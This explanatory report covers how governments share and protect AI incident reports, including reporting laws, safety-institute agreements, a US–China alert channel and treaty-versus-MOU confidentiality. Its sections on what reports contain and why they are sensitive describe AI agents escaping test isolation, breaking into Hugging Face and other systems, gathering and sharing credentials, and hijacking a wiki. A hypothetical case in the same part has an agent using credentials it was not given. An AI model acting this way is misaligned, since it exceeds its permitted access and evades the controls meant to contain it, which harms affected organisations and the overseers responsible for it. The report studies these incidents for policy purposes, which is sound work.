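# Confidentiality of AI incident information shared among governments

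## What an AI incident report contains and why governments pass it on

In an AI incident report, a developer or another party tells a public authority about harm, a near miss or dangerous behaviour involving an AI system. The European Union and California already require developers of the most powerful models to file such reports, and New York will do so from January 2027. The authority that receives a report usually keeps it from the public. Sending it to a counterpart abroad can cause problems, because the copy then comes under the receiving country's courts and its law on access to government documents, and the first country's promise of confidentiality does not bind either of them.

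The originator is the government that first held the information and passed it on. The recipient will often be an AI safety institute, a government body that tests advanced AI models, such as the UK AI Security Institute or the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Most of these institutes are not regulators, so they depend heavily on what developers volunteer and what other governments pass on.

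### What is in a report

An AI incident report can be very short. California's SB 53 requires only four items: the date of the event, the reasons it qualifies, a plain description of it, and whether it involved the developer's internal use of the model (text reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53*, 2025).

The EU expects much more. Its code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but the Commission accepts it as a way to show compliance with the AI Act, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) says that developers who sign the code must report the timeline, the harm and who suffered it, the chain of events, the model's part in it, the corrective measures and a root cause analysis. They must then update the authorities every four weeks and send a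 final report within 60 days of resolving the incident.

That root cause analysis is seldom available at first. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, warns in *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) that deadlines that assume the analysis is finished will produce premature and unreliable reports. Its members include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, so it has an interest in longer deadlines, but the point seems right. A report that a government forwards in the first week may contain errors.

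AI agents are systems that carry out many steps on their own and operate other software, and incidents involving them require the longest reports. In *Beyond Predictable Paths*, Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026) drew on 23 experts to identify what investigators need after an attack on an agent. Their list includes the full record of messages between agent and user, all the text the model produced while reasoning, every tool it called, the chain of people or agents who delegated the task, and the authentication tokens it used, which work much like passwords. They wrote the list for attacks on agents, but they think it could also be used to describe incidents where the agent itself causes the harm.

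OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) is a report of roughly this kind. In July 2026, during tests of their hacking ability, several of OpenAI's models got round the controls that isolated them from the internet. They broke into parts of OpenAI's own research systems and into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. The report contains a dated timeline, extracts from the models' reasoning, the software flaws they exploited, an analysis of causes and a list of remedies. According to its analysis of causes, OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 test tasks, and those 198 accounted for 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on a message board they had improvised. OpenAI concluded that agents which rarely gave up, even on tasks that looked impossible, had turned to increasingly risky methods.

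### Why the contents are sensitive

The basic facts of an incident are the least sensitive part of a report, and they often become public anyway. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) announced the intrusion on July 16, five days before OpenAI said its models were responsible.

Logs can contain users' private messages, which data protection law covers, and working credentials. OpenAI's agents reconstructed and shared 14 Hugging Face credentials with write access. Anyone who read an unedited log of that episode could have used those credentials until someone revoked them.

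Attackers can use a description of a weakness until the weakness is fixed. For ordinary software that may be a short time, because a patch ends most of the danger. After its agents exploited a package manager, for example, OpenAI told the maker about one of the flaws. A weakness in a model's behaviour probably lasts longer, since the developer may have to retrain the model to remove it.

The developer's analysis of causes creates a legal risk for the developer. OpenAI wrote that an internal team had noticed message-board activity and forbidden internet access in late May, about six weeks before the agents reached Hugging Face. A plaintiff could use that statement to argue negligence. OpenAI chose to publish it, so companies are sometimes willing to share such admissions, but a company that expects its confidential analysis to be used in court has a reason to write a vaguer one. Causal analysis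 also tends to reveal trade secrets, because explaining why a model misbehaved means describing how the company trained and tested it. Some trade-secret claims will be too broad. CalMatters (2025) reports that companies commonly use the trade-secret label to avoid sharing information about their models.

An incident report can also name people, such as the engineer who missed a warning, the employee who reported the incident against the company's wishes, or the customer whose account the agent entered. Deleting names does not always conceal identities, since a rare combination of details can identify a person or a firm.

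Pustozerova and colleagues suggest that someone might attack a system purely because the law requires a report afterwards, hoping that the report will expose the victim's confidential information. They know of no settled answer to how much of the evidence an authority should receive. The Frontier Model Forum argues that voluntary exchange quickly loses its value once participants fear that it will lead to a penalty, a lawsuit or an advantage for competitors. The Forum represents the firms that would do the reporting and gives no measurements, so its claim needs testing against fields with a longer record.

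### Who receives reports in December 2026

| Recipient | Basis | Deadline | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office | AI Act, Article 55 | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the code of practice | In force; fines possible since August 2026 |
| National authorities in the EU | AI Act, Article 73 | By severity | Applies since August 2, 2026, but the main high-risk duties do not yet |
| California Office of Emergency Services | SB 53 | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | In force since January 2026 |
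| New York Department of Financial Services | RAISE Act | 72 hours; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | From January 1, 2027 |
| AI safety institutes | Voluntary agreement | None fixed by law | No general duty to report |

Article 55 concerns general-purpose models with "systemic risk", in practice the most capable ones. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* puts the maximum fine at 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and incomplete information can also lead to a fine. Article 73 concerns high-risk systems, such as AI that screens job applicants. Pustozerova and colleagues explain that the EU has postponed the requirements for these systems to December 2, 2027 for one group and August 2, 2028 for the other. Article 73 kept its original date, so it applies to little for now.

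California sets a high threshold for reporting. A "critical safety incident" under SB 53 mostly means death, bodily injury or the realisation of a catastrophic risk, though it also covers a model that deceives its developer in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. Pho (2026) reported in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that the state considered the Hugging Face incident to be below the threshold. In November the state recommended wider reporting (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026), but the legislature has not yet acted. New York's law, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in its final form in March (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026), uses much the same form as California's but has a shorter deadline.

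Incident reporting in Europe also has gaps. OpenAI filed a report with the Commission after its agents took over a dormant German wiki and wrote about 18,000 posts there. It did not report a separate incident known as RubyGems, a Commission spokesperson told Euractiv in *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. Article 55 of the AI Act applies to models on the market, but OpenAI never released the model chiefly responsible for the Hugging Face break-in. Küsters, in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, points to the Act's exemption for testing before release. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, thinks the incident was still reportable but that future ones may not be.

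Authorities therefore learn a good deal outside formal reporting. In October the AI Office sent information requests to OpenAI and Anthropic because it found the documents they had volunteered insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which relays a Euronews story. Safety institutes rely on voluntary briefings. Information gathered in these ways can be as sensitive as a formal report but may lack the protection that a reporting statute gives.

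A state's exemption for incident reports doesn't apply to copies held by foreign governments. SB 53 exempts the reports from California's public-records act. New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026) also covers copies that the state passes to other government bodies, but it exempts them only from New York's own records law. A ministry in London answers requests under a British statute.

### Why a second government wants the report

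Developers sell the same model in many countries at once. If a model has learned to pick up stray credentials when it gets stuck, it will do so in any of them, and a government that hears of a case elsewhere can look for the same behavior at home. Damage also crosses borders, as when OpenAI's agents took credentials from Hugging Face machines in four regions. Other developers' models may come to pose the same problem, since OpenAI expects many of them, including open-source ones, to reach comparable capabilities soon.

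Sharing reports among governments works better than waiting for the developer to inform each one. Outside researchers found the wiki takeover, The Next Web noted, after OpenAI's monitoring and the AI Office had both missed it. OpenAI has said it is working with dozens of regulatory agencies worldwide on such behaviour, according to PYMNTS, but the company decides what to tell each one. An agency that has a copy of what another government received can compare the accounts.

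Many governments lack their own dependable source of incident information. Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026), in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, assessed 24 countries and found that fewer than 30% had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. They also singled out cross-border exchange of risk information as a gap. Their assessment used public information up to the end of August 2026, so it would miss any confidential channel between governments.

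How much information a second government needs depends on what it plans to do with it. A page of facts is enough to warn hospitals or banks. An institute testing whether another model has the same fault needs the causal analysis and probably some of the logs, which are the parts a developer least wants shared.

### A hypothetical case and three routes of exposure

Suppose a developer tells the EU AI Office that its agent, while doing a routine job for a customer, used credentials it was not given and so got into another company's systems. This case is invented, though the Hugging Face incident resembles it. The Office wants to send three documents to the UK AI Security Institute and to CAISI:

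- a fact sheet, with the dates, the model, the kind of credentials, what the agent reached and what the developer has done since;
- the developer's causal analysis, with log extracts, an account of how training may have encouraged the behaviour, and the weaknesses still open;
- the Office's own assessment, in which officials judge the developer's explanation and discuss a possible penalty.

Some weeks later a journalist asks both institutes for everything they hold on the incident. The company whose systems the agent entered sues the developer and wants the same documents as evidence. Both requests are plausible, and Bot Mutiny's tracker of OpenAI incidents already includes a lawsuit over the Hugging Face break-in. The documents could get out through records requests, court orders or onward sharing.

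The journalist makes a request under a public-records law, such as a freedom of information act. These laws give people a right to request documents held by government, which can include documents from abroad. To refuse, an official needs an exemption, which is a legal ground for withholding. A class exemption covers a type of document whatever it contains, while a harm-based exemption requires proof of likely damage. Some exemptions are also subject to a public interest test, which weighs the benefits of disclosure against those of secrecy and can lead to release. Exemptions differ from country to country, so one institute may have to release a page that the other may lawfully withhold.

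The plaintiff seeks documents through a court. Discovery, called disclosure in England, is the stage of a lawsuit in which a party can compel others to hand over documents. If handing them over would conflict with another country's law or interests, the judge may consider comity, the respect a court gives to those laws and interests, but may still order their production. A legally enforceable demand is a records request, subpoena or court order that the recipient government cannot lawfully refuse.

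Governments can also pass incident information on without an outsider prompting them. CAISI might pass the fact sheet to another federal department, or the UK institute might show the causal analysis to a contractor or a third government. Each additional government body that holds the information can then receive records requests of its own. Governments try to prevent this through originator control, the rule that a recipient may not pass on or publish information without the originator's consent. They often put the rule in a memorandum of understanding (MOU), a written arrangement that usually states intentions and is not legally binding. A non-binding MOU does not override a statute or a court order.

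Sharing adds more risk to some of the three documents than to others. The developer already holds its own causal analysis, and the plaintiff can demand it from the developer without involving any government. The journalist generally has no such right against a private company, so each government that receives a copy gives the journalist a new way to seek it. Sharing adds the most risk to the Office's assessment, because the developer may never have seen it, and only the EU's rules and courts governed its release before the Office sent it abroad.

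## What governments have agreed so far on sharing AI incident information

Governments have agreed to share research on AI safety, and the United States and China have agreed to warn each other about AI incidents. They have published no terms for sharing a full incident report, such as how one government should send it to another or how the recipient should respond to a public-records request for it.

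### Research results, warnings and full reports

Most of the agreements refer only to sharing "information", which can mean research results, urgent warnings or full incident reports. These need very different protection.

A research result might be a model's score on a hacking test or a better way to run the test. Institutes usually want to publish such results, so secrecy matters mainly before publication or when a result would help an attacker.

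A warning is a notice to another government that something has just gone wrong. It is useful only if it arrives quickly, so it contains few facts, and some may be incorrect. The fact sheet in the hypothetical case could serve as one. A warning needs protection mainly until the developer fixes any weakness it describes.

A full incident report arrives weeks later and includes the causal analysis, the logs and perhaps the officials' judgement of the developer. The admissions and trade secrets in it can stay sensitive for years. A government that sends a report needs to know who will read it and whether the recipient can refuse to release it. Research agreements seldom cover either question.

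### The network of safety institutes

The earliest relevant multilateral text is the Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science, released at a summit in Seoul on May 21, 2024. It lists monitoring AI harms and safety incidents "as appropriate" among the steps signatories might take, but it sets no procedure for passing incident reports from one government to another.

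Six months later, safety institutes and similar offices from nine countries and the European Commission met in San Francisco to launch the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. The network's *Mission Statement* (2024) affirms the Seoul Statement but does not itself mention incidents. Its four priorities are research, testing, guidance and the inclusion of more countries. Members plan to share the results of their domestic evaluations and the most relevant results of their research, both "as appropriate".

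"As appropriate" leaves each member to decide what to share, so a member that withholds something breaks no commitment. The mission statement also sets no rule for recipients, so a member that receives an unpublished test result could publish it or give it to a government outside the network without contradicting the text. Scientists who know each other can probably handle this informally, but officials holding a developer's causal analysis would want a written rule limiting further sharing. The network's aim of making information accessible to countries at all levels of development could conflict with such a rule.

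In practice, the members have exchanged work they meant to publish. In July 2025 the network released the results of its third joint test, which examined whether AI agents leak sensitive information or assist fraud, and how they perform in cybersecurity. According to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025), the AI Office was one of three members that ran the cybersecurity part, and the exercise was as much about testing methods as results, because small changes in a test's design can change the outcome. The subject is close to the hypothetical case, but a joint test with published results is poor evidence of how the same institutes would handle a confidential report.

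The network now calls itself the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a name that suits a body that compares ways of testing models rather than one that handles emergencies.

### Agreements between pairs of governments

The broadest promise to share information is in the MOU that the UK and the United States signed on April 1, 2024. The UK government's *Collaboration on the safety of AI* (2024), a summary of its main elements, says the two institutes intend to share information "across the breadth of their activities". The sharing must comply with contracts and with national laws and regulations. The minister who signed for the UK used the same words to Parliament two weeks later (Donelan (2024), in *UK-US Partnership on AI safety research*).

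That wording is broad enough to cover an incident report held by either institute. The summary does not mention incidents, confidentiality or onward sharing, though the full memorandum may say more. Its reference to national law leaves each country's public-records law in force, so the sharing clause does not protect a report once the other institute receives it. The reference to contracts probably matters more to developers. A company that volunteers information can require the institute not to share it, and the MOU would not override that condition.

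The two governments signed a second memorandum on September 18, 2025, covering AI, civil nuclear power, fusion and quantum technology. The full text, published by the White House as *Memorandum of Understanding Regarding the Technology Prosperity Deal*, has one clause on the UK AI Security Institute and CAISI. Under that clause, the two bodies are to work towards best practices in measurement and standards for AI models, improve understanding of what the most advanced models can do, and exchange staff. The clause contains no general promise to share information like the one from 2024, and the memorandum has no provisions on AI incidents or confidentiality.

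The memorandum does provide for information sharing under the heading of research security, where the two governments support sharing information on systems that identify threats to universities and other research bodies. They were evidently willing to name a particular kind of information, but they did not name AI incidents. The memorandum creates no legal obligations and leaves earlier agreements between the two governments unchanged, so it did not replace the 2024 MOU. It takes effect only alongside progress on a wider economic deal, and either government can end it by giving notice.

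The European Commission and Singapore's digital ministry signed an arrangement on AI safety in November 2024. It matters here because the EU's AI Office, unlike most safety institutes, receives incident reports that the law requires. Connected Automated Driving's *EU and Singapore strengthen cooperation on AI safety* (2024), a short notice on a website about automated vehicles, lists exchanges of information and best practice, joint testing, benchmarks, standards and research on general-purpose models. The two sides left room to add other areas later. The notice does not mention incidents, but it is a second-hand summary of a few sentences, so it is weak evidence that the arrangement leaves them out.

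Australia and the UK reached a similar agreement in 2026. The Australian Government's *Overview of the memorandum of understanding on artificial intelligence safety and security* (2026) says the two countries aim to share information and expertise on "emerging AI capabilities and risks" and on best practices for testing. They also plan to do joint research and support the network. The Australian government was still setting up its institute when it published the overview on May 25.

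An incident a few weeks later shows how much that wording leaves open. In June, an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of Australia's Medicare Statistics Reporting Service during an internal training and evaluation exercise, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). OpenAI reported no evidence that the model had reached records tied to individual patients. Australian officials could treat such an event as an emerging AI risk and brief the UK institute under the MOU, or treat it as a breach of a government system and leave it to their security agencies. The overview allows either choice and has no rule on what the UK could do with the briefing.

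| Agreement | Information it covers | Incidents | Confidentiality and onward sharing |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK–US MOU, April 2024 | All the institutes' activities, subject to laws and contracts | Not in the government's summary | Not in the summary |
| Seoul Statement, May 2024 | AI safety science | Monitoring, "as appropriate" | No rules for passing on reports |
| Network mission statement, November 2024 | Research and test results, "as appropriate" | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
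| EU–Singapore arrangement, November 2024 | General-purpose model safety, testing and standards | Not in the published notice | Not in the notice |
| UK–US technology memorandum, September 2025 | Measurement, standards and model capabilities | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Australia–UK MOU, 2026 | Capabilities, risks and testing practice | Not in the government's overview | Not in the overview |
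| US–China channel, September 2026 | Incidents | The channel's whole purpose | Not in either government's announcement of the channel |

### The US–China incident channel

The proposed US–China channel is the only one of these arrangements that is both between two governments and specifically for incidents. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed it on September 20, 2026, at a meeting in New York with Chinese Vice-Premier He Lifeng. It would carry notifications of AI incidents that could threaten national security, but Bessent did not explain how it would work (Lim and Kok (2026), in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*). A day later, Beijing had not said whether it accepted the proposal (Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*). The talks did not cover US export controls on chips, which might have made agreement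 harder.

US and Chinese economic officials discussed sharing information on AI risks and giving early warning of threats, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel*. Within the week, during Xi's state visit to Washington, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to a dialogue for exchanging views and a separate channel for incidents. The two countries also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications (ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026)).

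The United States and China each used a single sentence to announce a channel for communicating about incidents. The White House's fact sheet of September 25, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), announced a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents", where SI stands for "super intelligence". A day later, China's State Council, the country's cabinet, used almost the same words but wrote "AI incidents". ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both versions.

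This may be only a difference in vocabulary, since Trump dislikes the term "artificial intelligence" and proposed replacing it with "super intelligence". But it could also affect which incidents count. Superintelligence usually means AI far more capable than people, and a channel for that alone would exclude nearly everything companies report today. At their next meeting, in November, Trump said the two leaders had discussed superintelligence but did not define it, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026).

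Bessent gave more detail in a New York speech on November 10. He said the United States and China had agreed on a direct channel for alerting each other to serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Separately, he expected them to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. The American plan therefore keeps warnings apart from research, unlike the agreements among safety institutes. It does not appear to include full incident reports. EconoTimes noted that China's public summary did not list Bessent's topics for the dialogue.

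#### What would trigger an alert

A week after the speech, EconoTimes found that public statements still did not define a reportable incident. Bessent had referred to threats to national security in September and to "serious" incidents, a looser test, in November. Even a single government can find it hard to decide whether an incident qualifies, as California did with the Hugging Face intrusion.

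Christopher LaRoche argues in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, as summarised by EconoTimes, that without shared criteria for giving notice and a common understanding of how to respond, one country could mistake a technical accident for an attack. That risk is a good reason to have the channel. It also means that a government sending an alert must say whose model was responsible and that nobody ordered the intrusion.

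A government may not know those things in time. Hugging Face announced its intrusion days before OpenAI named its own models as the cause. If the agents had instead entered a Chinese ministry's systems, the Chinese government could have spent those days facing an unexplained attack from American machines. The US government could have sent a useful alert only if OpenAI had told it first. Lim and Kok list the private sector's absence as a gap in the plan, and for this reason it may be the most serious one.

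#### Who would operate it

The public statements do not specify which office would staff the channel or what either country should do after an alert. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University told Lim and Kok that named contact points, a system for classifying incidents and emergency procedures would help establish facts and intentions early in a crisis. Sun also thinks the channel can work without deep trust, because both countries need only accept that they share certain weaknesses.

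Earlier direct lines between the United States and China have not always worked. Lim and Kok give the example of 1999, when US officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts after American aircraft accidentally bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. Manoj Harjani, a researcher in Singapore, thinks the two governments could easily set up the alert system but doubts whether they will use it effectively.

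Confidentiality also depends on which office handles the alerts. Bessent and He, who handled the proposal, are economic officials, but a warning about a cyber intrusion might go to intelligence or military staff, who usually keep records under stricter secrecy rules than a civilian ministry does. A developer whose information goes into an alert cannot yet know which rules would apply.

#### How confidential an alert would be

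Neither government mentioned confidentiality in its sentence about the channel. A developer would probably worry less about a journalist requesting information shared with China than about the Chinese state or a Chinese competitor using it. On September 8, three US agencies had accused six Chinese companies of training their models on the output of American ones, and said the Chinese government probably knew. China called the accusation groundless. A few lines of a log would be of little use for that kind of copying, but an explanation of how training produced a behaviour might help a rival developer.

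EconoTimes reports that Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution suggests starting with limited technical exchanges that do not reveal sensitive details. A short warning could meet that condition if it left out the method of attack, but a causal analysis detailed enough to be useful would reveal such details.

#### The position after the November summit

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on November 19 and agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI, BigGo Finance reported. The next day Bessent added that they had agreed humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported that neither country had explained by November 28 how that understanding would work. These agreements cover how to use and control AI,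 but not who would send an alert about an AI incident or when. The two presidents may return to the subject in December, when they are expected to meet at the G20 summit in Miami, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times.

### How the agreements apply to the hypothetical case

Of the agreements described here, only the network's texts link the EU AI Office, the UK AI Security Institute and CAISI, the three bodies in the hypothetical case. The network's mission statement would support joint work on why agents pick up stray credentials, but it does not provide for sending the developer's causal analysis, the Office's assessment, or the fact sheet as a warning.

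Without agreed terms, the Office can still send all three documents if EU law allows it, but it would have to set its own terms on how they are stored, who may read them and what may be published, and get each recipient to accept them. Negotiating takes time, and a warning becomes less useful each day it is delayed. The Office might reasonably send the fact sheet at once with a short covering note and hold back the other two documents.

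The causal analysis could still reach Washington if the Office sends it only to London. The 2024 UK–US MOU covers information from all of the two institutes' activities, and the UK government's summary has no exception for documents received from others. British officials might well ask Brussels before passing the analysis on, but the Office would be relying on their courtesy unless it had secured originator control in advance.

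The information could be passed on again through the US–China channel. Suppose the developer is American and its agent is also running on a Chinese company's computers. The US government might want to warn Beijing about the same fault, using facts it knows only from the AI Office. When announcing the channel, neither government said whether the United States would first need the EU's consent.

The US bodies in these agreements are federal, but the mandatory American reports go to state authorities. A report filed in California would have to reach CAISI before CAISI could share it with the UK government, and the agreements between the two national governments do not require the state to send it.

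## What a promise of confidentiality between governments commits them to

A government that promises to keep another government's incident report confidential agrees to limit who sees it, to use it only for certain purposes and to resist demands to disclose it. It can seldom guarantee secrecy, because its own courts and records officers apply domestic law.

### The parts of the promise

A promise of confidentiality can have six parts:

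- Secrecy: the recipient keeps the information from outsiders, and sometimes also keeps quiet about having it.
- Limits on use: the recipient uses the information only for agreed purposes.
- Originator control: the recipient gets the originator's consent before passing the information on or publishing it.
- Security standards: the recipient stores and transmits the information in an agreed way, such as on encrypted systems.
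- Return or destruction: the recipient gives back or destroys its copies when it has finished with them.
- A duty to warn and resist: when a legally enforceable demand arrives, the recipient tells the originator before complying and claims whatever exemptions it can.

A government that promises only secrecy can still use the information against the developer. Its regulator could open an investigation based on the causal analysis of an incident without publishing that analysis. Developers who volunteer information may fear this more than publicity, and only a limit on how the recipient uses the information addresses that fear.

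Originator control restricts sharing with other governments and departments as well as with the public. The reasoning is that the originator knows why a document is sensitive and what it promised its own source. But the originator is a government, so it can consent to publication against the developer's wishes unless its own law prevents that. The rule is also hard to apply to what the recipient writes for itself. If British officials read the causal analysis and then write a memo on why agents pick up stray credentials, it may be unclear whether they need the AI Office's consent to share the memo.

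If officials sent the causal analysis back after a month and nobody kept a copy, they could not release it in response to later records requests. But archive rules may require them to keep it, and destroying a document after someone has requested it can be a crime.

### Treaties, MOUs and domestic statutes

A treaty creates obligations under international law, and a memorandum of understanding (MOU) usually does not. British government guidance distinguishes the two mainly by whether the parties intend to create legally binding obligations, and it recognises no hybrid, according to passages a peer read out in Parallel Parliament's *Working Practices (International Agreements Committee Report) Debate* (2022).

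Officials signal that intention through their choice of words. *Australia’s practice for concluding less-than-treaty status instruments*, guidance from Australia's foreign ministry (DFAT), replaces the treaty words "shall", "agree" and "obligations" with "will", "decide" and "commitments" for an MOU. Its model MOU has the participants settle disputes by consulting each other and rules out referring them to any tribunal.

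An instrument's title is a less reliable guide to whether it is binding. A Council of Europe document on British practice notes that some states also use "MOU" for binding instruments. Drafters also sometimes mix treaty and MOU vocabulary. In one cybersecurity MOU in the Cyber Policy Portal's database, each participant "undertakes" to protect confidential information. That is treaty language in British practice, but the same text disclaims any binding obligation.

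The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, is working on guidance about non-binding agreements. In June, Fife (2026), in *Non-Legally Binding International Agreements*, presented a provisional definition of them as written agreements that "as such" create no rights, obligations or other binding effects under international law. The definition includes agreements made by government agencies, so it would cover an MOU between two safety institutes. Fife added that such an agreement can still have binding effects under a participant's domestic law.

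Governments often prefer MOUs because they are quicker to make. In the UK, a treaty that needs ratification must lie before both Houses of Parliament for 21 sitting days, according to UK Parliament's *Scrutiny of international agreements*. MOUs do not have to go through that procedure, as a House of Lords committee noted in UK Parliament's *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Rwanda*. MOUs can also be hard to find. Inner Temple Library's *FAQs researching treaties* says the UK does not publish them, although the government did publish the one with Rwanda. A developer may therefore be unable to read the terms meant to protect its report.

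A domestic statute differs from both because the officials and judges of the country that passed it have to apply it. A treaty does not always have that effect. In the UK, a treaty changes domestic law only if Parliament passes an Act implementing it. The US Constitution makes treaties part of federal law, but courts directly apply only those they consider self-executing, meaning those that need no further legislation. Agreements that the EU concludes bind its institutions and member states.

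Mentioning a treaty in a statute may not be enough to bind officials to it. Legal Guide's *Radiation & Carcinogens* shows that an Irish Act on radiation prints the 1986 nuclear notification convention in a schedule. Whether an Irish official must follow a particular article depends on what the Act says about it.

### Why an MOU cannot by itself prevent disclosure

The central argument about MOUs has two premises and a conclusion:

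1. A records officer or judge who decides whether to release a document applies domestic law.
2. An MOU does not change domestic law.
3. An MOU therefore cannot by itself prevent disclosure.

Officials and judges apply domestic law, as English judges did in the Binyam Mohamed litigation when they ordered disclosure of American intelligence against the US government's wishes. But domestic law often leaves officials a choice. Some exemptions permit an agency to withhold a document without requiring it to, and agencies publish a good deal that nobody has demanded. An MOU can settle how the agency uses that discretion, so it prevents some disclosures that the law would have allowed.

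Whether domestic law lets a government withhold the information can also depend on what the two governments agreed. An exemption may require proof that a foreign government supplied the information in confidence, or that releasing it would damage relations with that government. A confidentiality MOU signed before the transfer is good evidence of both, and the evidence is stronger if the shared document carries a matching label. A general statement that two institutes will share information is much weaker evidence, because it shows only that they expected to cooperate.

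An MOU usually leaves domestic law unchanged, and the securities regulators' MOU expressly says that it does. But a legislature could pass a statute forbidding officials to disclose anything they receive under an MOU with a foreign authority. Signing an MOU would then have a legal effect, which is one way to understand Fife's remark about domestic law. The statute would still be the source of the records officer's duty, so if the legislature repealed it, the MOU alone would not stop a release.

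The conclusion therefore holds, but it needs the words "by itself" because an MOU can still help. It is most useful when the recipient's law already has a suitable exemption and the official needs evidence to invoke it. If no exemption applies, even the best-drafted MOU can only give the originator some warning.

If a treaty has domestic force and judges must apply it, its ban on disclosure could prevail over a records law, depending on how the country ranks the two. The ban has to be clear enough for a judge to apply, though, and the treaties that governments use to share incident information are often vague about disclosure.

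### Responding to a demand after it arrives

The *Multilateral Memorandum of Understanding* (2002, revised 2012) of IOSCO, the international organisation of securities regulators, contains a detailed clause on legally enforceable demands. Regulators use the memorandum to exchange bank records, trading records and witness statements when they investigate fraud. In its *Enhanced Multilateral Memorandum of Understanding* (2016), IOSCO called the original the global benchmark for cooperation in enforcing securities law.

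Under paragraph 11(b), a regulator that asked for non-public information may disclose it only for the permitted uses or "in response to a legally enforceable demand". If it receives such a demand, it is to notify the sender before complying and assert any available legal exemptions or privileges. It is also to use its best efforts to keep the information confidential.

Advance notice gives the sender time to object, explain what harm disclosure would cause or alert the company concerned. But the text sets no minimum period, so a day's notice would satisfy it. It also does not specify whether "best efforts" includes appealing a court order.

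The clause might even help someone requesting the documents, who could argue that the sender can't have expected complete secrecy because it knew the law might compel disclosure and sent them anyway. The recipient could reply that the sender also secured a promise to claim every available exemption, which shows that it wanted to prevent disclosure.

Information can also become public without any demand, because the permitted uses include enforcement proceedings, which may take place in open court. The recipient needs the sender's consent to use information for a purpose outside the general framework of its original request. A company cannot use the MOU to block a release, because paragraph 6(d) gives outsiders no right to suppress information.

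Although the MOU creates no legal obligations, IOSCO checks whether regulators can comply with its terms. Applicants complete a questionnaire on their legal powers and supply copies of the relevant laws, and a team of experienced regulators verifies the answers. If a member later becomes unwilling or unable to comply, a committee of IOSCO chairs can end its participation, which is a serious sanction for a regulator that depends on foreign evidence. A departing member must continue to protect the information it has received, but the MOU's main text does not require it to return or destroy that information.

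AI safety institutes could copy the wording, but most lack the statutory powers to collect and protect evidence that securities regulators generally have. The clause also fits unsolicited reports badly. Paragraph 11(b) covers what a "Requesting Authority" receives, and the MOU defines that as an authority making a request. A separate paragraph commits authorities to keeping unsolicited assistance confidential but has no procedure for legally enforceable demands, so the same wording would provide no such procedure for an AI incident report that one government sends on its own initiative.

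### Settling the terms before sending anything

Article 26 of the Council of Europe's *Convention on Cybercrime*, a treaty usually known as the Budapest Convention, covers unsolicited information. A government may send another country what it has found in its own investigations if that might help the other country investigate a crime. Before sending the information, it can ask the other government to keep it confidential or to accept other conditions.

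If the recipient cannot comply, it must tell the sender, which then decides whether to share the information anyway. A recipient that accepts the information on those conditions must honour them. Article 28 applies much the same rules to information that a government has requested, but only where the two countries have no other mutual assistance treaty or similar arrangement in force. It also lets the sender require an explanation of how the recipient used the material.

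The arrangement forces the recipient to examine its own law early. An official who knows that a records law might compel release should tell the sender while it can still decide not to share the information. But the official has to predict who will request the document and how a court will rule, and may be too optimistic because the agency wants the information.

Neither article contains a procedure for a disclosure demand that arrives after the recipient has accepted the conditions. Under the general law of treaties, a state cannot use its domestic law to excuse a breach, so the sender could complain that the recipient had broken international law. By then, though, a judge would probably have ordered disclosure and the document would be public.

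The Council of Europe's explanatory report accepts that secrecy has limits in criminal cases, because many legal systems require prosecutors to disclose evidence that helps the accused, and evidence used at trial normally becomes public. The negotiators also thought it inappropriate to demand absolute confidentiality when a government is obliged to provide the assistance. That reasoning applies less well to Article 26, under which a government can decline to send anything.

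Practice under Article 26 resembles AI incident reporting. The Cybercrime Convention Committee's *T-CY Guidance Note #14* (2025), which records the common understanding of the treaty's parties, lists incident reports and cybersecurity vulnerabilities among the information that governments send. The conditions they attach include a ban on transfer to another country without the sender's consent (originator control). Some conditions require the recipient to give notice or get permission before any use that might make the information public. A sender can therefore write the duty to warn into its conditions even though Article 26 does not mention one.

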